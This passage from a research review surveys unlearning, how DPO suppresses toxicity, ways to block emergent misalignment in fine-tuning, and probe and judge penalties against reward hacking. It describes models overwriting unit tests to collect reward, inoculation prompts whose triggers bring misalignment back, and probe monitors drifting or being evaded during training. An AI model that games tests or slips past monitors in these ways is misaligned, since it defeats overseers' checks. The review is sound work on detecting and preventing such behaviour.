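where $N$ is random noise, and then distills the unlearned model into it. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the old weights, which makes relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation. On WMDP, with the existing model Gemma-2-2B, it also slowed relearning, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88% on average and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too little there, since they distilled on an amount of text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.

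Image classifiers show a similar gap between outputs and internals. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares unlearned classifiers with ones retrained without the forgotten class. Two methods, Amnesiac and SSD, reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero and kept it above 97% on the others, but the resulting networks' representations still differed considerably from those of the retrained networks. The unlearned and retrained networks therefore cannot be treated as equivalent, although this difference does not prove that the forgotten class would return quickly.

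### Keeping knowledge out, or in weights that can go

The standard for real absence of knowledge is a model that never saw the material, like Rathi and Radford's filtered models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard in models with public weights. But as Li and colleagues point out, a user can still add the knowledge to a filtered model by fine-tuning it.

Filtering also depends on labels for a huge amount of text. If a classifier misses a biology article, the model still learns from it, and the knowledge can end up anywhere in the network. Gradient routing is meant to control where that knowledge goes. *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies the gradients from each training example by a mask, usually made of 0s and 1s, so that examples on a chosen subject update only a chosen region of the network. The trainer can then delete that region.

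*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) improves on this with selective gradient masking (SGTM), which masks the gradients of the weights instead of the activations. The experiment removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia and compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. When the labels contained errors, SGTM had a better trade-off between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge than either filter.

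The likely reason is that the separation reinforces itself. Once the designated weights hold most of the biology, an unlabelled biology article mainly updates those weights too, even though no mask directs it there. Deleting the weights then removes what the model learned from the article. A filter would have missed the same article, and its knowledge would have stayed in the finished model. SGTM has to run during initial training, so it can't be applied to a model whose biology knowledge is already spread across all its weights.

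## What happens inside a model when toxicity or another trait is trained away?

In the best-studied case, training leaves the parts of the network that produce toxic text almost unchanged and adjusts the rest of the network to activate them less. Trainers can also try to stop a model from acquiring a trait. This can work very well in a short training run, but the trait may later return along other directions or on other inputs.

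### How DPO makes a model less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a model that is now long outdated but small enough to examine neuron by neuron. Each of its 24 layers contains a block of 4,096 neurons, called an MLP. Neuron $i$ compares the incoming activation $x$ with a key vector $k_i$ and adds a multiple of a value vector $v_i$ to the network's running sum:

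$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i .$$

The function $\sigma$ is close to zero for most negative inputs, so a neuron contributes little unless the activation points along its key. The researchers trained a toxicity probe on the last layer and picked the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of the strongest from the final activation made the text less toxic, so these vectors affect what the model writes.

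Training the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. But the keys and values of the toxic neurons barely changed, and their cosine similarities with the originals stayed above 0.99. Instead, many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up and shifted the activations reaching those neurons away from their keys.

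Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of the toxic keys by ten to bring the behaviour back. Toxicity rose to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before, so the toxic vectors were still usable. But this may not have reversed what DPO had done, because such a large multiplication might make any version of GPT-2 more toxic. Applying it to the original model as well would have shown whether it undid DPO's shift or outweighed it.

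Later work found evidence against the explanation that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by quieting the most toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, took four pre-trained models that had not been through DPO and set the activations of their 256 most toxic neurons to the average values those neurons have after DPO. If the explanation were right, toxicity should have fallen almost as far as it does under DPO. Instead, the change produced 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% or less in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

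The rest of the reduction came from small shifts spread over all the neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of them moved the activations away from the toxicity direction, while the others moved them towards it. Yang and colleagues reproduced the effect without any training by changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each. They lowered the activations of neurons that pointed towards toxicity and raised those of neurons that pointed away from it. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, but slightly lowered text quality.

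Both accounts describe suppression. The second gives less reason to expect that deleting the toxic neurons would complete the removal, since those neurons account for little of what DPO changed. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as "thinly masked" and expect small disturbances anywhere in the network to expose them. Neither study ran a relearning test, but the results on cruelty to animals in *RepSelect* are consistent with suppression, because brief retraining fully undid the effects of the standard methods.

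### Choosing the training answers with a probe

Lee and colleagues studied DPO on ordinary preference pairs. Wehner and Fritz tested whether it matters if the preferred answer is chosen using a classifier that reads the text or a probe that reads the activations. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training, which gave toxic replies to 23% of toxic comments. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity estimate to the loss to try to limit how toxic the model became.

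The tests after training used two kinds of probe. Held-out probes came from the original model but were not used in training, and retrained probes were fitted to the trained model. The score is AUC (also called AUROC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training | Toxic answers | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier ranks answers | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
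| DPO, one probe ranks answers | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes rank answers | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| The same, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| The same, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Each row is a single training run with one random seed, and the toxicity rates come from 100 test prompts. The classifier therefore beat the single probe by three answers, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about five. The classifier also had an advantage because it scored the final test. The fine-tuning result is just as fragile. When Wehner and Fritz trained with ten probes at the same setting in a preliminary search, they got 37% instead of 35%, and plain fine-tuning gave 40% instead of 38%. Repeating a run changed the result by two points, almost as much as the three-point change from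 adding the probes.

The search also varied the weight of the probe term from 1 to 1,000. Toxicity was 37% at the lowest weight, then 36%, 32% and 34% as the weight increased. The two-number model predicts that a heavier penalty changes little once another direction can produce the behaviour, but the results are noisy enough that they could also hide a real effect of the weight.

### Why a lower AUC is ambiguous

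The most striking numbers in the table are the AUCs after DPO. When the text classifier ranked the answers, a retrained probe reached only 0.770, but with ten probes it reached 0.992. One might conclude that the classifier removed the concept of toxicity and the probes left it in place. At least three explanations fit the drop:

- The model may no longer represent toxicity as clearly as it did.
- It may represent toxicity in a form that these probes miss. They are linear and read one average activation per answer at one layer.
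- There may be too few toxic answers left to train or test a probe properly.

The last explanation deserves more weight than it usually gets. Each original probe was trained on 500 answers, of which about 115 would be toxic at a toxicity rate of 23%, but only about 55 at 11%. The test is also imprecise, because an AUC of 0.770 on 100 answers, 11 of them toxic, has a standard error of roughly 0.09. The toxic answers that remain after training may also be milder, which would make them harder to tell from harmless ones. Running every model on the same fixed set of toxic and harmless answers would remove this problem.

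Wehner and Fritz suggest that the AUCs are high because training on probe-ranked pairs favors keeping the features the probe uses, which the model needs to distinguish good answers from bad ones. This hypothesis is hard to reconcile with their method, because the DPO loss never includes a probe score.

A high AUC for a toxicity probe doesn't prove that the model is inclined to produce toxic text, because the probe can't distinguish that inclination from the ability to recognise toxicity. For example, representing the abuse in a comment can help a model answer it politely. AUC also depends only on the order of the probe's scores, so it can stay at 0.99 while every score falls.

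Including probes in the fine-tuning loss may have slightly shifted how the model represents toxicity. The single probe used in training had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after plain fine-tuning, while a retrained probe scored 0.973. Toxicity was still as readable as before, perhaps along a slightly different direction. One would expect this when the gradient passes through the probe, although the differences are small enough to be noise.

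### Keeping a trait out during fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is the general malice that models can pick up from narrow training data such as insecure code. Three methods are meant to let a model learn the narrow task without the malice, and none of them changes the answers in the training data.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the concept unavailable during training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the steps. The trainer first fine-tunes the model normally and records how its activations change. The main directions of that change, or the SAE features in it, are then candidates for inspection, and the trainer picks those that represent the unwanted concept. A second fine-tuning run starts from the original model and deletes these directions at chosen layers:

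$$h\leftarrow h-QQ^{\top}h,$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of unit length that span the concept. The later layers can't use the concept to fit the data, and no gradient encourages the earlier layers to strengthen it along these directions. After training, the deletion stops and the model runs normally.

Preventative steering instead supplies the unwanted trait during training. It uses a persona vector, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as the difference between the average activations for answers that show the trait and for answers that don't. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2025, add this vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards.

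The two-number model shows why this could work. Suppose the data call for a trait of total strength 1, and the model starts with $a=b=0$. Deleting $a$ during training leaves the loss $(1-b)^2$, so $b$ grows to 1, and the finished model has the whole trait. Steering adds a fixed amount $s$ instead, which makes the loss

$$(1-s-a-b)^2 .$$

If $s=1$, the loss is already zero, so training doesn't change the weights, and the trait disappears when the steering stops. If $s=0.6$, the weights learn the remaining 0.4.

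CAFT fails completely in this calculation because fitting the data requires the trait. Writing insecure code may not require malice, since a model can learn it either as a narrow habit or as one expression of a malicious character. Deleting the malicious character still lets the model learn the narrow habit, so CAFT can work when that habit fits the data well enough.

Chen and colleagues studied preventative steering in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They preferred it to steering a finished model because it did less damage to general ability, but they did not measure its effect on whether the model refuses harmful requests. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examines this for vectors representing flattery and hallucination, because steering in other settings has had unintended effects on safety.

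### Inoculation: the same idea with a prompt

Inoculation prompting also supplies the trait during training, but it does so with a written prompt, so it needs no access to the activations. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the method on math problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example began with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish on other questions without the prompt, though it still often wrote in capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model almost never wrote in capitals but still often used Spanish.

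Inoculating against emergent misalignment with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply reduced misaligned answers after training on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Inoculation also reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B. The wording matters, because a prompt of similar length that only said the model writes code had no such effect.

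Tan and colleagues think the prompt works by making the trait less surprising. If the prompt already makes a Spanish answer likely, training on that answer should do little to change the model's general behavior. They tested this by first teaching a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as asking for Spanish outright. The effect was weaker in the corresponding test with Alice, who writes in capitals.

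The weakness of inoculation is that the model may learn to show the trait when a prompt resembles the training prompt. Tan and colleagues found that even an ordinary instruction about writing code could bring out broad misalignment in models inoculated on insecure code, so they distinguish inoculation from unlearning. Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem and warn that the prompts that trigger the trait are hard to list in advance. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that in their experiments, harmless prompts and even prompts with the opposite meaning could act as triggers.

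That paper also offers a way to predict which prompts will bring back more of the behaviour, which is to compare their activations with those of the inoculation prompt. Prompts with closer activations bring back more of it, and this similarity predicts their effect better than comparing the texts does. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried a newly invented token in place of an ordinary phrase. All the cues that contained the token still raised misalignment, and versions that negated the cue or replaced the token with English synonyms often did too.

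This is relocation across inputs, although inoculation penalizes nothing. The model reaches a low loss by showing the trait in one context, but a wide range of inputs turn out to count as that context. Preventative steering could have the same flaw, since a model might learn to show a trait only when its activations lie far along the persona vector. The two-number model can't represent this because it has only one input.

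### Does blocking a concept eventually fail?

The interpretability company Goodfire objects to methods that simply block what the data teach. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model learning math from answers written in pirate-speak. Goodfire argues that if the trainer removes the pirate directions from each gradient, the model will learn another way to express pirate-speak. According to a footnote, blocking a concept "will eventually fail" if the data imply that the model needs to learn it. The essay reports no experiment on this. It also lists both CAFT and preventative steering among the methods that inspired the company's own, so Goodfire does not reject all training that uses a model's internals.

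The closest test comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, who used a penalty instead of removing part of the gradient. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. To find the features behind the resulting misalignment, they looked for SAE features at layer 20 that had changed most during ordinary fine-tuning. They kept those that made the original model misaligned when strengthened and made the misaligned model better when reversed, allowing for features that work in the opposite direction. The 20 best became the target. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

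$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\theta}-z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2\Big],$$

where $z_k^{\theta}$ is its strength in the model being trained and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ its strength in a frozen copy of the original on the same token. Features that fall with misalignment get the mirror image.

After one pass through the data, misalignment on new prompts was 40% without the penalty, 21% at $\lambda=1{,}000$ and 2.8% at $\lambda=100{,}000$. The strongest setting also made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 avoided most of this incoherence and still cut misalignment from 38% to 3%. Penalizing 20 random features had no effect. Penalizing the features found with financial advice also reduced misalignment when the training data were about health, law, careers, education, cars or insecure code, which supports the idea that the same internal mechanism is involved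 across many inputs.

Unlike the penalty on Chinese features, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty was much less effective against misalignment at the final layer, next to the output, although the SAE there came from a slightly different model. Its effect is therefore harder to explain as that of an indirect penalty on outputs. At similar performance on the training task, it also reduced misalignment more than inoculation, preventative steering or a penalty on changes in the model's token probabilities. The penalty on token probabilities does act on outputs, but it discourages the intended changes along with the unwanted ones.

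Misalignment gradually returned with further training, even under strong penalties. With $\lambda=3{,}000$, it reached about 32% after two passes, although the penalty term stayed near zero throughout and the 20 features were barely active.

Misalignment still returned when the later layers were frozen, so the model did not need to change them to get around the penalty. Replacing the layer-20 activation of every generated token with the original model's activation eliminated misalignment, which places the cause at that layer or earlier. A new search found other layer-20 features that could steer the behaviour about 60% as effectively as the first set. Training with a larger set of 100 features from both searches kept misalignment lower, but further directions may have remained.

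This is the clearest case so far of relocation across directions in a language model. It supports Goodfire's prediction, although bad financial advice doesn't obviously require general malice, and models under the penalty gave such advice almost as reliably as before. Their training loss was slightly higher, however, so malice could still help reduce the little error that remained. In Fel and colleagues' equation, a deleted property grows back at a rate that depends on how much it would reduce the remaining error, so a task can need a concept to varying degrees. A small benefit means slow regrowth, which would explain why the penalty seemed to work after one pass but not after further training.

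*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) also found that supervised fine-tuning undid more of an edit when the training data opposed it more strongly. One internal edit cut the average refusal rate of several models from 90% to 6%, and another shortened their answers from 108 to 61 tokens. Supervised fine-tuning on data that opposed the first edit more than the second brought refusals back to 61%, but preserved an average of 73% of the shortening. Both effects remained almost intact after preference-based training. The results varied widely between models, so these averages don't predict how long a given edit will last.

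Stopping training early can sometimes prevent emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that this worked for models trained on code. In models trained on bad medical advice, misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty did reduce misalignment from bad health advice within one pass over the training data, so blocking may delay misalignment where early stopping can't prevent it. They report the longer runs only for their own method, so it is unclear whether preventative steering, which gives the gradient less to counteract, would have worked for longer.

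## Which penalty better prevents reward hacking?

Neither penalty is consistently better. In one set of coding experiments, the best internal penalty slightly outperformed a judge, and in another, both mostly failed. In a biography-writing task, a judge did far better than a probe. The outcome depends more on the size and form of the penalty, the share of hacks the monitor misses, and how often the model can earn the reward without hacking than on whether the penalty is internal or applied to outputs.

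### One signal, two penalties

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. An answer earned a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the tests, although no prompt suggested it. Both tried this from the first step, but their solutions usually failed even the tests they had written. They then tried to solve the problems but succeeded too rarely, and after about 25 steps they went back to overwriting the tests, this time successfully. The same sequence appeared with five random seeds.

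Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to code to find an internal signal of reward hacking. One sentence in each pair described gaming a measure, and the other described doing the work it was meant to measure. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, which ranked the two sentences correctly in all 20 remaining pairs. During training, this direction separated hacks from other answers with an AUC of 0.97, while control directions such as verbosity scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked the hacking much less closely.

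As described earlier, their additive penalty subtracts $\alpha\max(z_i,0)$, where $z_i$ is an answer's relative shortcut score. The multiplicative penalty instead rescales the reward of any answer with an above-average score:

$$r'_i=r_i\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big)\quad\text{if } z_i>0.$$

The function $\sigma$ rises from 0.5 towards 1 as $z_i$ grows from zero. Wu and Tang set $\alpha=2$ for both penalties and compared them with a penalty from a judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku. They asked the judge in general terms whether an answer seemed to exploit the evaluator. The table gives the percentage of test problems on which each model hacked, then the percentage it solved when it could not tamper with the tests.

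| Training | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9 / 1.2 | 78.9 / 1.9 |
| Judge penalty | 31.6 / 8.1 | 23.6 / 4.3 |
| Additive shortcut penalty | 64.8 / 4.2 | 47.8 / 3.0 |
| Multiplicative shortcut penalty | 24.9 / 12.0 | 15.1 / 5.1 |
| No loophole during training | 2.5 / 15.2 | 1.9 / 6.8 |

The form of the penalty mattered more than where the signal came from. The two shortcut penalties use the same direction in the same layers, but their hack rates differ by 40 points for Phi-4-mini and 33 for Llama. The judge and the multiplicative penalty differ by only 7 and 9 points. This second comparison is rough because Wu and Tang don't give the size of the judge's penalty or try it in multiplicative form. They also attribute the judge's weaker result to acting only at inference, although they list it among the training-time methods.

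Arithmetic explains much of the gap between the two forms. When $z$ is positive, $\sigma(z)$ is above 0.5 and the factor $1-2\sigma(z)$ is negative, so the multiplicative penalty turns the reward for a suspicious answer into a loss. For a successful hack with $z=1$, it lowers the reward from 3.5 to −1.6. The additive penalty lowers it to 1.5, which is still three times the reward for an honest failure, and lowers it below that reward only if $z$ exceeds 1.5.

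That becomes harder as hacking spreads. Suppose all the hacks in a group have the same shortcut score and all the other answers share a lower one. If a share $q$ of the group are hacks, each hack has $z=\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, which is above 1.5 only when $q$ is below about 31%. When 80% of the answers are hacks, $z$ is 0.5, and each hack keeps 2.5 under the additive penalty but still ends up with a loss of 0.9 under the multiplicative penalty.

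The same calculation fits Wu and Tang's results when they varied $\alpha$. Raising it from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's hack rate under the multiplicative penalty from 84.0% to 24.9%, and higher values brought little further improvement. At $\alpha=1$, a hack with $z=1$ earns a reward of 0.94, which is more than an honest failure earns. Wu and Tang credit the multiplicative form with concentrating on high-reward hacks and sparing answers that earn little. That probably helps, but the reward's change of sign looks at least as important.

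The two shortcut penalties had similar effects on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-4B, the hack rate fell from 79.0% to 47.9% with the additive form and to 18.1% with the multiplicative form. On Qwen3-8B, it fell from 75.2% to 44.0% and 16.0%, respectively. Even the best penalty left far more hacking than training without the loophole.

### A score that could not vary

Wu and Tang state that they take the score from the activations at the prompt's last token, but this can't be right as written. In these models, an activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it, so all 16 answers to a prompt have the same activation at that token. Their scores would be identical, every $z_i$ would be zero, and both penalties would disappear.

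The word "prompt" is probably a slip. The penalties clearly changed the results, Wu and Tang elsewhere describe projecting each answer's own activations onto the direction, and an AUC of 0.97 would be impossible if the score didn't depend on the answer. But anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which tokens of the answer to use.

Reward hacking may also depend on how the model represents the prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports that a training term limiting how far the model drifts on the prompt itself reduced hacking with no loss of accuracy. Swapping prompt activations between models could also transfer hacking or reduce it. Because such a term acts on how a model represents the whole task, it does not need to separate a hack from an honest answer to the same prompt, unlike a shortcut penalty.

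### How large does a penalty need to be?

If the explanation for the two forms is correct, a penalty should start to work once a detected hack earns less than the alternative. *hacktrace* tests this over a range of penalty weights $\lambda$. It trains Qwen3-8B, with up to 16 seeds per setting, on a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests minus $\lambda$ times a probe's score. Without a penalty, 82–91% of the passing solutions were hacks. The share was about the same at $\lambda=0.5$ (81%), but fell to 30% at $\lambda=1$ and to 1–5% at $\lambda=2$ and $\lambda=10$.

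At $\lambda=0.5$, the probe detected the cheating well, giving cheating solutions an average score of 0.88. But the penalty still left them a reward of 0.56, compared with about −0.08 for a failed attempt. Doubling the weight leaves a small positive reward, and quadrupling it makes the reward negative. Unusually, the prompt in this experiment told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary" and named the shortcut, so the penalty suppressed behavior the prompt had encouraged.

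A heavy penalty also increases the reward lost to false alarms. At $\lambda=10$, late in training, one probe's penalty on honest passing solutions averaged 1.99, twice the reward for passing, while another's averaged only 0.05. By step 360, neither model cheated on the test problems, but the model trained against the first probe submitted no code on 90% of its attempts, compared with 21% for the other. This collapse in submissions did not occur with a version of the first probe trained on more complete labels.

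A model that doesn't hack can sometimes solve the task honestly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used number puzzles that a model could either solve or bypass by tampering with the files. A solved puzzle earned 1, a failed one 0 and a hack $1-p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. A hack therefore always earned more than a failure, yet all three penalties brought hacking below 20%, and larger ones reduced it further. The model was able to solve these puzzles, and a model that solves 80% of them earns 0.8 on average by trying, more than the 0.75 it would earn by hacking under the lightest penalty.

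The comparison therefore depends partly on task difficulty. On easier problems, Wu and Tang's Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking. Llama solved fewer and did return to it. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner. Wong and colleagues also found that fewer runs ended in hacking on easier problems with Qwen3-4B. Without any monitor, all ten runs on their hard problems did, compared with six of ten on their easy ones. Doubling the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the lower rate was not simply because hacking took longer to appear.

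Khalifa and colleagues also found that increasing their output penalty on the puzzles reduced hacking on tasks the penalty didn't cover. After training without a penalty, their model hacked in 38% of its passing solutions on HumanEval, a standard coding test, and 14% on LeetCode problems. Increasing the penalty lowered these rates to 15% and 3%. But the original model had hacked on only 3% of HumanEval, so much of the tendency to hack acquired in training remained on that test.

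### Monitors that make mistakes

Tampering with a file is easy to detect without error. Wong and colleagues studied monitors that do make errors, in three environments with ten seeds for each setting:

- **Coding.** The prompt mentions the function that runs the tests, and a model that defines its own version replaces the real one.
- **Medical chat.** Patients suggest a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The reward is 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a mistaken patient.
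- **Biographies.** The reward covers accuracy, quality and detail, but counts detail double, so inventing facts pays.

The first attempt on the coding task used two plausible monitors: a probe trained on examples of deception from other datasets, and a judge, Qwen3 235B, given a general description of reward hacking. Whenever a monitor flagged an answer, the model lost 3 points, the full value of a correct solution. Most runs still ended in hacking with either monitor. The models' ability to solve problems honestly ended slightly above its starting level with the judge and slightly below it with the probe.

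The probe may have performed worse because it targeted deception, which was only weakly associated with hacking in Wu and Tang's models. The shortcut direction might have been a better target in this model too, though theirs were different models.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these matched or outperformed the real monitors, even though the real ones were at least as accurate before training. Random errors are equally likely on every kind of hack, but real monitors systematically miss some kinds, and training can favour those.

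But systematic blind spots are not needed to explain why the first monitors failed. Let $m$ be the share of hacks a monitor misses, $f$ the share of honest answers it flags, and $p$ the share of problems the model can solve. A hack then earns on average $0.5+3m$, and an honest attempt earns $0.5+3(p-f)$. Hacking pays if

$$p<m+f.$$

With a random monitor that is 90% accurate, honest attempts earn more than hacks once the model's solve rate passes a threshold of 20%, which is where Qwen3-4B started on the hard problems. Its solve rate had reached 35% by the time hacking usually broke out, and at that rate a hack earns 0.8 and an honest attempt 1.25. On stored examples, the deception probe missed 49% of hacks and flagged 10% of honest answers, which puts its threshold at 59%. The judge's threshold was 36%. Hacks therefore earned more than honest attempts under both monitors from the first step,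 before training could degrade them. A random monitor with 70% accuracy has a threshold of 60%, so this calculation gives no reason to expect it to stop hacking. It compared favourably with the real monitors partly because they were weak.

### Why did the pilot's probe work?

*Steering RL Training*, an earlier pilot by the same team from December 2025, had a more encouraging result. With the same model and coding loophole, a probe penalty ended hacking in all three runs. Hacking still occurred in one of three runs with a simulated monitor, even though the monitor was 90% accurate and the probe was only 80% accurate during training.

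The accuracy figures are misleading because they count false alarms as well as missed hacks. Each run with the probe produced about 51,000 answers, of which at most three were hacks, so nearly all of the probe's errors must have been false alarms. The random monitor, by contrast, missed a tenth of all hacks. The pilot's judge was also only about 50% accurate, but it caught 85–95% of hacks and still gave some protection when used as a penalty.

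The probe's training data probably explain most of the difference between the two studies. The pilot trained its probe on hacks and honest answers to held-out problems of the same kind. The later study first used a probe trained on deception in other settings. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs, it again suppressed hacking, both in repeats of those runs and with seven new seeds. According to an appendix, these runs used a medium-difficulty problem set that overlaps with the probe's training problems, so the results may overstate how well the probe works. The *hacktrace* probes were also trained on data from the same model and the same kind of task, and they worked at high weights.

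The number of runs also matters, and three successes in a row are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate as high as 63%. The pilot's shorter training, 200 steps against 400, seems less important, because models trained against the later study's deception probe were already hacking within the first 200 steps. But the pilot can't show whether its three runs would have stayed free of hacking with longer training.

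### Dropping answers instead of penalizing them

Screening removes flagged answers from the update, so training doesn't directly raise or lower their probability. In the pilot, it was less reliable than a penalty. Hacking broke out in four screening runs and one penalty run across all monitors. But screening did slightly less harm to coding ability at the same accuracy, because a false alarm only removes an honest answer from training and doesn't push the model away from it.

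In the larger study, screening failed in four of ten runs even with perfect labels. Wong and colleagues count an answer as a hack only if it overwrites the tests and its solution is wrong, so a correct solution that overwrites the tests stays in the training data and earns full reward. Training therefore reinforces overwriting the tests, which leads to hacking. A penalty on true hacks discourages overwriting, while screening only removes some of the answers that do it.

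Better labels would address part of this. *hacktrace* compares probes and text classifiers trained to detect any attempted shortcut with ones trained to detect only successful shortcuts. Where the model could edit the tests, those trained to detect any attempt ranked attempts above honest work with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.998. Those trained to detect only successes had AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65, and most were worse than chance, because failed attempts had been labelled as negative examples.

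### What happens to the monitor

Penalties can change the model in ways that weaken the probe. Wong and colleagues measured this representation drift by comparing probe scores for the same answers on the trained model's activations and the original model's. With the deception probe, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the average drift was −0.24. The probe was already missing hacks when it read the original model's activations, and drift grew only after hacking had become common, so drift made the failure worse but doesn't seem to have started it. The drift may be evasion or a change in what the model treats as deceptive.

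The drift was concentrated around the monitored layer. Scores fell for the probe at layer 22, which supplied the penalty, and for the one at nearby layer 18. They did not fall at layer 9, and they rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. This looks like the relocation the two-number model predicts, although the gradient never passed through the probe.

Wu and Tang report that the shortcut direction hardly moved during training, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99. They checked this in models trained without their penalty, so the direction could still drift in models trained with it.

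A low hack rate can hide such a change. The probe trained on hacks from the coding task showed no drift when Wong and colleagues repeated the three runs that had supplied its data. On new seeds it suppressed hacking as intended but drifted by −0.32, even more than the deception probe. In one run with a more sensitive deception probe, no hacking appeared, but the probe became a much worse monitor. It flagged about 60% of the answers at the start, all false alarms, and almost none by the end. The share it caught from a stored set of hacks fell from 89% to 48%.

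Wong and colleagues looked for a penalty strong enough to stop hacking but weak enough to leave the probe intact. They measured a penalty's relative size by dividing its average over the first 20 steps by the rest of the reward. Hacking was less common in runs with relatively larger penalties (correlation −0.65), but the probes in those runs drifted somewhat more (correlation −0.24). Penalties equal to half the reward for a correct solution didn't prevent hacking at all. Penalties proportional to the probe's score, up to twice the reward for a correct solution, caused 40% of runs to collapse into almost entirely wrong answers. Screening with a probe produced no drift, but hacks that the probe missed could still spread.

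### Judges and other readers of text

Judges also lose accuracy when they supply the penalty, and their accuracy beforehand poorly predicts how well the trained models perform. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were almost equally accurate on stored examples (85.2% and 85.7%), but models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

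A second judge held out of training gives only limited protection. In three runs that trained against Qwen3 235B, its accuracy as a judge fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30–34% on the same answers.

A monitor kept out of training may be more reliable if it is a different kind from the one used in the penalty. In *hacktrace*, a penalty based on word frequencies failed. By step 240, the classifier's AUC on the model's passing solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheating had returned to 46% of them. A probe not used in that training still flagged 96% of the cheating solutions that the classifier scored as honest. Not all text monitors failed, however. A classifier built on 22 features of the code's structure and literal values kept an AUC of 0.98 over the same period, with 1.2% cheating.

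### The improved monitors

Wong and colleagues then applied what they learned from coding to the other two environments. They lowered the thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced the hardest problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable model as the judge and switched the probes from penalties to screening. The table shows the change in the hack rate, in percentage points, relative to training without a monitor.

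| Environment | First probe | Improved probe | First judge | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | no reduction | −22.4 | some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies | no reduction | −9 | no reduction | −86.2 |

In medical chat, both improved monitors reduced agreement with mistaken patients to the level of models trained without the loophole, and the probe lowered performance by only 1.2 points. The probe was poor at detecting hacks, with an AUC of 0.65. At its new threshold it flagged 75% of the stored hacks, up from 18%, but also 48% of the other answers. Screening only left out these wrongly flagged answers, whereas a penalty would have punished them.

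The judge did much better than the probe on the biographies. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in examples collected beforehand, but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Easier data and screening, which had helped elsewhere, made the probe slightly worse. The judge's success depended on both the lower threshold and the stronger model. The judge probably did better because a large model can recognise false claims about a famous person from its own knowledge, while a probe in a 4-billion-parameter model depends on whether that model registers that it is inventing them.

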